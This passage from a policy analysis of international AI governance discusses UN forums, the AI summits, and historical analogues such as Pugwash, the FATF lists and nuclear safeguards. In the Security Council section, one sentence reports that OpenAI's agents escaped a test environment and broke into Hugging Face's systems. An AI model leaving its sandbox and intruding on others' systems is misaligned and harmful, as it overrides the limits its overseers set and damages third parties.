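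Even a refusal is useful if it is on the record, because its wording shows what the outsider rejects. In a 2025 statement at the UN, the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies but offered to work with other countries on innovation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said Washington was still discussing whether to coordinate with partners on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). A host who took both statements seriously would drop any plan for a world regulator and bring Washington a short list of specific harms to discuss.

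### The host's choices

A universal meeting gives every country at risk a say, and nobody can call it a rich countries' club. But if 163 delegations each speak for three minutes, the speeches alone take more than eight hours. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". A small meeting can get to the point sooner, but it may leave out countries whose help the group will need later, for instance to stop companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

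Companies bring technical knowledge that governments lack, but they also use meetings to lobby. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency launched an AI for Good Global Commission whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and China's ZTE. Stokel-Walker reported that the commission has no members from civil society or academia, and that an open letter objected to this. An institution that invites companies should probably also invite some of their critics.

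Officials speaking in public often address mainly voters at home. In private they can try out an idea and disown it later, but nobody outside the room can hold them to what they said. Many policy meetings use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A host can also hold a public session for statements in the morning and a closed one for talks in the afternoon.

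The host must also decide what kind of document to aim for. As with assessments, governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved, but requiring their approval gives the most reluctant participant the most influence over the wording. The host can instead write a chair's summary of the discussion as it understood it, which no participant can veto but none has to stand by.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

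The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as its scientific panel. The Dialogue is open to all states, admits companies and is held largely in public. It covers only civilian AI and ends in a chairs' summary. The United States let the resolution pass but strongly opposed the project at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

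The first session, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Attendance counts range from 2,200 people, in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, to more than 4,200, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that over 60 ministers attended.

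The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She told the meeting that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry is agile enough for AI security, because industry understands where AI is heading and government does not. She also offered to spread American AI through bilateral diplomacy, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Her speech did not attack the UN and was milder than the American one the previous September.

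China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and for more help to developing countries. He said countries have a right to choose AI products without anyone forcing them to take sides, presumably a reference to American pressure. He also invited everyone to a conference in Shanghai later that month, where 29 countries signed up to China's proposed AI organisation. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), contains nothing specific about catastrophic risk, and neither does the transcript of Strickland's speech.

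Most other governments had come to discuss access to the technology. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance", and Pakistan and Zimbabwe backed a global fund for AI. More than 1,500 written submissions had arrived before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. For an institution worried about catastrophe, this is a serious drawback of including every government. Countries with no frontier laboratory to restrain and many citizens without good internet access reasonably had other priorities.

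A few speakers did announce steps that could lead to rules. Germany announced a national institute to test advanced systems, and Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work towards a study for a global AI treaty. But EJIL: Talk! found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary of the results. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these were AI's promise and its wider effects, the divide between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The inclusion of human rights shows that a chair's summary can match participants' statements only loosely. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and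 China, a large bloc of developing countries. These omissions don't show opposition to human rights, but they weaken the claim that views converged.

The Dialogue meets next on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with new co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Its current mandate covers no sessions after that. The location could affect attendance, because the United States will decide who gets a visa. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) reports that African representatives complained in Geneva about how often their experts are refused visas for such meetings.

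### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The hosts of a separate series of AI summits did seek an agreed text. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, for a small group of governments and companies. Its declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and the United States and China endorsed it. China did not join the next day's statement on testing models before release, which Britain agreed with a smaller group of like-minded governments.

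| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Notable refusals | What the text contained on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None among the leading AI powers | An explicit warning |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China | A plan to define thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India | The US and the UK | Praise for earlier summits' safety work |
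| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | None among the leading AI powers | General support for secure and trustworthy AI |

In Paris the French hosts turned the agenda towards economic opportunity, inclusion and the environment. The United States, which has most of the computing power, still refused to sign the declaration, and Vice President JD Vance used his speech to warn against excessive regulation. Britain, which had started the summit series, also refused, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

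New Delhi looks like a success by comparison, but the United States signed a text that was voluntary throughout and required it to give up nothing. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that on 20 February 2026 the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The same day, India's technology minister said he was trying to maximise the number of signatories and hoped for more than 80, according to Common Dreams, which expected the United States to stay out. The United States signed a day later without having changed its position. The number of signatories roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, but the 2026 text no longer contained an explicit warning of catastrophe.

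The summits' side agreements have arguably done more about outsiders than their declarations have. The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set. One was the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, even though China's government did not sign the ministers' statement there. But Zhipu and several other signatories did not publish a framework by the agreed deadline, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

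Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Richardson reports that Swiss official Jorge Cancio has already asked for realistic expectations and small, steady steps.

### Company heads at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the day after President Trump rejected global control of AI at the General Assembly, France convened the Security Council to hear from some AI developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, spoke. Yoshua Bengio also spoke and called the dangers "real and imminent", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

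Amodei made the most specific requests. He asked for common standards for testing models and for international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also suggested "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to make such weapons by any means, so a new ban would help mainly if it also required AI developers to act, such as by screening their models for dangerous abilities.

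The company heads disagreed on some points. Delangue also wanted better disclosure of incidents, but he objected to "fear-based narratives" and thought the greatest danger was that power over AI would be very unevenly spread. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of his company, Hugging Face. He said the company used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools had tighter restrictions, which was awkward for governments that see open Chinese models only as a threat.

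China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Kratsios told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and that international bodies should stick to sharing best practices. Two American companies had asked the Council for more international cooperation than the US government would accept. An institution that had talked only to that government could easily have missed this difference.

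It is harder to show that the 2026 session influenced the United States or China. The Council had already held AI meetings in 2023, when China warned against AI becoming a "runaway horse", and in 2024, when the American secretary of state chaired, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. American support for international AI governance has fallen since then. The two governments announced an incident channel two days after the 2026 session, but they had been discussing one beforehand, so the Council can claim little credit.

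### The Pugwash conferences

Nuclear history offers a longer record, with archives. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as individuals and talked in private, and the meetings became a regular series. Soviet scientists could attend only with their government's approval. Western critics saw this as a reason to distrust the Soviet scientists, but it also meant that those scientists could report back to people with power.

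By the early 1960s, talks on banning nuclear tests had stalled over underground explosions, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union suspected they would be spies. At a 1962 Pugwash conference, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would record tremors in each country and reduce the need for visits. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

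The offer failed anyway. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections, while Khrushchev had understood from private conversations with Americans that about three would do, and he felt misled. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. An idea from an unofficial meeting had reached a head of government within months, but it did not settle the dispute. The confusion over numbers also shows that a listener in informal talks may mistake a personal opinion for an official offer.

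The case for influence is stronger on missile defence. At a 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against missiles would drive the other side to build more missiles. Many Soviet participants thought this perverse, since a defence kills nobody, and Premier Alexei Kosygin was still making that objection to President Johnson in 1967. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used interviews and Soviet documents to argue that years of meetings had persuaded influential Soviet scientists, who then made the case at home.

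There are other explanations for the treaty. Moscow's own system worked badly, the Americans had begun building theirs, and both governments wanted to save money. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had not been part of the Pugwash meetings, also urged his leaders to accept limits, in a secret letter of 1967. The Pugwash scientists probably made the treaty happen sooner by giving Soviet leaders a respectable argument for limits that were also becoming convenient, but the conferences alone are unlikely to have produced it.

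The closest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought senior Western and Chinese scientists together since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One difference is that companies now hold much of the relevant knowledge, and their researchers often own shares in the company whose product is under discussion.

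### The genome-editing summits and He Jiankui

In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on editing human genes. Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to every later generation, and the organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" of such editing until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the use.

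In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The 2015 statement had no legal force, and China's existing guidelines carried no serious penalty. An ambitious researcher could also decide for himself that he had met the statement's conditions. He Jiankui pointed to a 2017 report by the American academies, which had accepted that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. His work did not come close to meeting the report's criteria.

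The debate had also left scientists with no obvious office to call if they learned of such a plan. Several American scientists knew something of it, and some advised him against it, but none stopped him or warned the public in time. The summit's organisers could have filled this gap by naming a confidential contact in each country when they published their statement.

The earlier debate did help with the response to the experiment. The organisers in Hong Kong could condemn it within days because they already had a standard to judge it by. More than a hundred Chinese scientists also denounced it. A Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, his country's health ministry called them premature. The World Health Organization set up a registry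 of gene-editing research and later recommended a channel for reporting dangerous or illegal work.

Other outsiders may still test this norm. American start-ups announced research into embryo editing in 2025, though none had claimed a pregnancy. The larger problem for AI is that a first violation could kill millions, and a norm that becomes effective only after someone breaks it would do little to prevent that. He Jiankui's experiment harmed or endangered a few children, so the rest of the world could learn from it and pass laws.

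### Do forums give cover for inaction?

Sceptics argue that a government under pressure to act on AI can send a delegate to Geneva and claim to have acted. They can point to the Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, which finished negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1996 and has not produced a treaty since, though diplomats still meet there. It works by consensus, so any member can block a programme of work.

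Defenders can cite the ozone negotiations. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that mostly committed them to research and further talks. This looked like evasion, but they also set a target of 1987 for binding limits. Informal workshops in 1986 let officials and scientists explore options without committing their governments, and the Montreal Protocol followed on schedule. Negotiators probably could not have agreed on it so quickly without the earlier talks.

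These examples suggest that a forum's value depends both on whether it leads to an agreement and on whether it delays other measures. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year and a forum leads governments to postpone national rules by two years. If those rules would have cut the risk by a tenth, the delay adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk. An eventual agreement that halved the risk for ten years would remove about 5 points. The forum is then worth holding if it raises the chance of such an agreement by more than 4 percentage points. If the postponed rules would themselves have halved the risk, the forum must raise that chance by more than 20 points, which would be difficult for a two-day meeting.

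The sceptics' case is therefore strongest where governments could already do something substantial but wait for the forum instead. Baerbock seemed to have this in mind in Geneva when she told governments and companies not to wait for the next Dialogue, or for all 193 states to agree, before protecting children from AI (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Hosts could reinforce her message by asking each delegation to report what it has done at home since the last session. The forum has less to delay in the case of an outsider such as the United States, which was not about to accept international rules anyway.

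### Signs that a forum is working

For catastrophic AI risk, attendance is a useful sign only if it includes American and Chinese officials who can change policy, and safety staff from the frontier laboratories and the main publishers of open models. A second American adviser or a researcher from Moonshot would have added more to the Geneva meeting than another thousand spectators. Rank matters too. If the United States sends someone more senior to New York in 2027, it will probably be because it expects something there that it wants to influence.

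A changed position is better evidence, but as New Delhi showed, observers have to check whether the position or the text changed. The strongest evidence would be an outsider accepting wording it had rejected, or adopting another country's definition in its domestic rules. Tanner and colleagues report that the risk categories of the international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law. If the Chinese drafters took them from those reports, international discussion has influenced law in a country that no binding AI treaty covers.

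Forums that work also tend to lead to smaller meetings, with fewer speeches and a narrower task. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. The New York hosts could find other problems in Amodei's list. If no smaller group has met by May 2027, the General Assembly should renew the Dialogue only in a different format, because another two days of national statements would mostly repeat the previous ones.

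## Conferring and withholding standing

Standing is a recognised status, such as member, observer, certified or listed as deficient, that changes how others treat an actor. Institutions can confer it selectively, whereas any state could send a delegation to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, so attending did little for a government's reputation. A bad status can hurt even a country that has never joined the institution or asked it for an assessment.

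### Why anyone would care about a status

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground aircraft. In 2015 its auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's supervision. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which ruled out new Thai routes to American airports. Thailand replaced its aviation regulator and re-examined its airlines, and in 2017 ICAO lifted the warning it had issued about the country's supervision.

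Thailand belongs to ICAO, but other governments could have done the same to a country that had never joined, because they control their own airports. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that each government decides for itself whether to stop flights, but an international audit gives them all a reason to act at about the same time.

An outsider that cares only about money will respond if a bad status would cost it more than getting a better one. Suppose an AI company earns $20 billion a year abroad and could meet a safety standard for $1 billion a year. If customers who provide 10% of those earnings refuse to deal with uncertified companies, it loses $2 billion a year and should comply. If those customers provide only 2%, it loses $400 million and will probably ignore the standard. Before an institution confers a status, it therefore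 has to know who will act on it, whether banks, insurers, chip suppliers, voters, other governments or someone else.

| Status | What it changes | What the actor accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | A vote, and a share in writing the rules | All the rules | India in the IAEA |
| Observer | A seat in the room without a vote | Very little | Bangladesh in China's new AI organisation |
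| Partner under partial rules | Some of the trade or help that members get | Selected obligations | India in nuclear trade since 2008 |
| Certified | Access to markets that require the certificate | A standard, and checks on it | Countries whose airlines may open routes to the US |
| Listed as deficient | Extra checks and higher costs | Nothing, until it agrees to a repair plan | Myanmar in international banking |

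Companies can usually get only a certificate. An exception is *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a proposal from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation. It would give large AI developers votes, although states together would hold twice as many. Any country where such a developer is headquartered would get a founding seat, partly to give it less reason to form a rival body with other states.

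### Who should decide, and on what evidence

Technical staff should establish the facts, and governments should separately decide a country's status. Staff can test a model or interview a regulator without knowing much diplomacy, but listing a country has political consequences that elected governments should answer for. If the institution publishes both the staff's findings and the governments' decision, readers can see when the two disagree.

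Powerful states will probably demand a large share of the votes. Trager and colleagues note that the IAEA reserves board seats for whichever ten countries are currently most advanced in nuclear technology, and suggest something similar for AI. This would help keep the United States and China at the table, but it would also put the countries with the most dangerous projects in charge of judging those projects. A reasonable compromise would let them help write the standards but bar them from voting on their own cases.

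Laws are the easiest evidence to collect and to fake. An assessor of AI rules should also ask whether the regulator has ever delayed a release, whether it has engineers who can repeat a company's tests, and whether it heard about the last serious accident from the company or from a newspaper.

If a non-member country refuses to let assessors in, the institution should report it as "not assessed" rather than claim without evidence that it is dangerous. But refusal must have consequences, or every careless country would refuse. Banks and buyers could treat an unassessed country much like one found deficient until it cooperates.

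### The Financial Action Task Force

The best evidence that standing can change a non-member's laws comes from finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has 40 members, two of them regional organisations, but it also judges countries that have no vote in it. Most of these countries have joined regional bodies that apply the same standards, so they are only partly outsiders.

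The FATF's grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to a plan for fixing them. Its black list is for the worst cases, which in 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Neither list prohibits banks from doing anything, but banks have paid large fines for handling criminal money (HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012), so they tend to ask customers in listed countries more questions, charge them more or drop them.

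In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse tested whether being listed by the FATF leads countries to change their laws. She compared when listed and unlisted countries criminalized terrorist financing in a form that met the FATF's standard. Listed countries were more likely to pass such a law, and the effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance. In the years she studied, the FATF normally considered a country for listing if it had failed at least ten of 16 key recommendations.

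Thailand shows how listing can lead to reform. The FATF identified the country's weaknesses in 2010 and issued a sharper warning in February 2012. Thai banks needed foreign partners, so they wanted the problem resolved. Parliament passed a law on terrorist financing early in 2013, and the FATF removed Thailand from its list that June. Comparing listed and unlisted countries is difficult because listed ones have more left to fix, but the timing of Thailand's reform is hard to explain without the list.

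In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to choose which economic variables to control for, so that they would not attribute the effects of, say, a recession to grey-listing. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

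This effect is surprisingly large, and the estimate may be too high if investors were leaving for the same reasons the FATF listed the country. Matthew Collin and colleagues (2016) found a milder effect in records of international payment messages, with listed countries receiving up to 10% fewer payments. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect of blacklisting on bank flows. The list probably does cost countries money, but the 7.6% estimate is too uncertain to plan around.

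A list of countries that supervise AI badly would at first have less force than the FATF's lists. Banks check those lists because their own regulators punish carelessness, whereas a hospital that buys a chatbot from a badly supervised country usually faces no such penalty. Governments would first have to create one, or at least stop buying such products themselves. Lists also have the least effect on the most powerful countries. In 2016 FATF assessors gave the United States their lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies. One bad grade was not enough for a listing, but it is hard to imagine banks abandoning the dollar even if the United States had been listed.

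### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India received partial standing without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had rejected. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates their sales by consensus. Since 1992 the group's normal rule has been that members sell reactors and fuel only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities. The rule exempts the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, and India is not one of them.

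In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group's 45 members made an exception for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted until the last days. In return, India made or repeated several commitments:

- to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, and put 14 of 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection by 2014
- to accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access
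- to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests
- to bring its export controls into line with the group's, and not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.

Six of the 14 reactors were already under inspection or due for it, so the deal extended inspections to eight more. Supporters, including IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that India was never going to give up its weapons and that some inspection was better than none. Critics replied that South Africa had dismantled its bombs before joining the treaty, and that India had now won most of the trade benefits while keeping its weapons. They also expected imported fuel to free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons.

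The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025. But Pakistan's arsenal grew almost as fast without a waiver, so rivalry probably explains much of the increase. The waiver's damage to the rule is easier to see, because China later sold Pakistan more reactors, claiming that an older contract covered them, and India's critics had little basis left for objecting.

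I find it hard to avoid the conclusion that the group sold the waiver too cheaply.

 It did not require India to stop making material for weapons, and a new Indian test would not end the waiver automatically.

The earlier illustration of ten AI projects shows how an institution might weigh such an offer. Eight members carry a 0.1% risk each, and two outsiders carry 1% each. If one outsider cuts its risk to 0.5% in return for partial standing, the total falls by about half a percentage point. If one member then insists on the same lighter terms and its risk rises to 0.5%, most of that gain disappears. If a second member does the same, the total risk is higher than it was before the offer.

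### Taiwan's safeguards and AI chips

Taiwan is under IAEA inspection although it has no seat in the agency. Its government ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, while it still represented China in international bodies. In December 1971 the IAEA's board recognised Beijing instead. That month, the agency, Taiwan and the United States concluded an agreement under which IAEA inspectors check nuclear material and equipment that came from America. This agreement, an older one and Taiwan's continued acceptance of its treaty duties together let the agency inspect all nuclear material on the island. The IAEA calls the island "Taiwan, China" in its documents and describes its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental.

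The arrangement worked partly because Taiwan depended on the United States for fuel and security. Taiwan secretly pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s and again in the 1980s. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear official defected with evidence, the United States made Taiwan close its largest research reactor, which inspectors alone could not have done.

This matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register that gives each of these chips a unique identity and records who owns it. A register that left out Taiwan would miss most chips at the factory, where they are easiest to count, but a UN body could not admit Taiwan as a state over Beijing's objection. The IAEA avoided the question of statehood by attaching the duties to the nuclear material. A chip agency could make a similar agreement with Taiwan's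 authorities and the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

China would have less reason to tolerate it, though. Inspections that kept nuclear weapons out of Taiwan suited China, while a chip register might help the United States enforce its restrictions on chip exports to China. The agency could reduce this problem by registering chips bound for every country, including the United States, and by giving China the same totals as everyone else. Manufacturers would also want inspectors to count finished chips at the warehouse rather than on the production line, where they could see trade secrets.

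### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, roughly as ICAO audits them. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards for civilian AI and whether its regulator could enforce them. The country would license the development and release of frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The suggested thresholds were 10²⁴ computing operations for a model and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. The computing threshold is now very low for a frontier model, but Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it.

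Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. They might have to do both to keep their own certificates. Governments often leave others to punish a rule-breaker because they lose trade if they do it themselves. Under this design, they could avoid enforcing the rules only by making a collective decision not to.

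The scheme's weakness is that it depends on a few large markets. Trager and colleagues accept that if one key state left, others could follow, leaving the scheme voluntary. If the United States, which has three quarters of the compute in the largest known clusters, never joined, certified countries would have to give up products that rely on American models. Most would surely make an exception, and the certificate would mean little. The scheme looks much stronger against a small state that hopes to attract companies avoiding regulation elsewhere. Another weakness is that software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, and anyone can download an open-weight model.

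Certifying countries has an advantage over certifying firms because domestic regulators deal with the laboratories, which gives foreign inspectors fewer chances to steal secrets. But a careful company in an uncertified country suffers along with the careless ones. It may respond by lobbying its government to join, as the designers would want. If the government still refuses, the company needs a way to earn good standing on its own.

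### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at Seoul and four more joined later, offered such a status. All 20 were to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. The signatories included Chinese, Emirati and American developers, so the commitments reached companies whose governments would not have accepted a common treaty.

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. The scores measure only the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

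The promise still led twelve companies to write down what they would treat as too dangerous, and lawmakers later built on the idea, for instance in the EU's code of practice. But the British and South Korean governments gave signatories their good publicity by announcing them on the day they signed, and a company that then published nothing stayed on the list. The hosts could have called the companies "applicants" in Seoul and confirmed as signatories in Paris only those that had done what they promised.

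### The World AI Cooperation Organization

A state that fails one institution's test can now seek standing in another. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by 12 August the organization had 38 founders. China was the first to ratify, as Xinhua reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted the agreement nine days later, according to the Russian news site Vesti.

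The political analyst Anna Sytnik describes the text of the WAICO agreement in a commentary for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Any state may join, and each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. WAICO covers only civilian AI and intends to help align technical standards, but it has no permanent independent body of experts. It may take money from companies and individuals, with no limit on any one donor's share. Sytnik, who is broadly sympathetic to the project, thinks it has yet to prove that it is more than a vehicle for Chinese influence. No G7 or EU country has joined, and Bangladesh chose to be an observer.

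*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) compares the plans for WAICO with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. Those that admit members by shared values, such as the G7's process, mostly focus on rights and safety, while WAICO combines open entry with an emphasis on development. The study predates WAICO's founding agreement, and most of its researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but the agreement's entry rule matches the study's description.

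If an institution doesn't test its members' conduct, a bank or buyer can learn nothing from a country's membership about how safe its AI is, but membership can still be worth having. Sytnik reports that Beijing has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and will give 30 countries a weather-warning system. António Guterres also spoke at the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese proposal, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A government that a Western-led institution has listed as deficient could cite all this as proof that it is a respectable AI power.

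The US State Department has responded by drafting a letter telling partners that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, and bodies whose expectations conflict with it. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and such a body, according to The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. It was unclear whether the United States would send the letter. If it did, a country's standing would depend on which power it had chosen, and a government with reckless laboratories could be in good standing with either.

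China's invitations to join WAICO suggest that the organization could be put to better use promoting tests for dangerous capabilities. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported that in November China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States to join. The United States is unlikely to accept, but smaller countries could ask to observe and propose that WAICO adopt one or two of the tests that institutes elsewhere already use. Several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and they might take a test more seriously if it came from WAICO in Shanghai than if it came from an institute in London.

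### How a status loses its value

Governments can use a list to hurt rivals or spare friends. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF named 23 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, all outside its membership. Many complained that members with similar faults had not been named. The FATF later replaced the scheme with one that also covers its members, but suspicion has not disappeared. In 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan was on the grey list thanks to India. Pakistan did have deficiencies, but his boast made it easier for Pakistani politicians to dismiss them.

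An AI institution can check for this bias by removing country names from a sample of its files and asking new assessors to grade them. If allies consistently get a better status than rivals with the same grade, the institution is deciding status on political grounds. Outsiders will notice the bias too, and are likely to stop sending evidence.

When the standard for a status is too low, almost every applicant gets it, nobody loses it, and holders behave much as they did before. The institution can compare what a company tested, published or delayed in the year before it gained the status with what it did in the year after. It can also ask insurers and large customers whether they treat holders differently. If they don't, the institution should raise the standard or make the status expire so that holders have to requalify.

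Certifiers that compete for clients can end up lowering their standards, even if each starts with good intentions. Shipowners pay private classification societies to certify their ships as sound, and can switch to another society if they dislike the verdict. The tanker *Erika* had changed societies the year before it broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts ruled that the Italian society that had certified the ship was partly responsible for the spill. In AI, the warning sign would be a developer changing certifiers or moving its headquarters soon after a refusal or just before an inspection.

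When a ship changes classification society, the leading societies' rules require the old society to pass its records, including any overdue repairs, to the new one. AI certifiers could agree to do the same even if relations between their governments were poor. A developer could still leave a strict certifier for a lenient one, but the lenient certifier would receive a record of the developer's unfixed problems and could not later claim not to have known about them.

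## Watching programmes that have not agreed to be watched

A certifier sees only the records that a developer hands over, so it gets nothing from an outsider that refuses all assessment. Large programmes are still hard to hide completely, because they need land, electricity, equipment and staff, and some of the staff talk about their work. An institution can gather much of the evidence of such programmes without the outsider's consent. For example, international law does not prohibit photographing a country by satellite.

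### What an outsider reveals anyway

Remote sensing means measuring something from a distance. Satellites can photograph a building site, seismometers can register an explosion thousands of kilometres away, and filters can catch radioactive particles that the wind carries over a border.

Such measurements sometimes change what a country does. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, were rising again. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. But China was a party to the protocol and had promised to stop, so it could not dismiss the evidence as easily as an outsider could.

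Exporters and customs officers keep records of what a country buys, including parts with few innocent uses. Scientific papers show what its researchers are working on, and a halt in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

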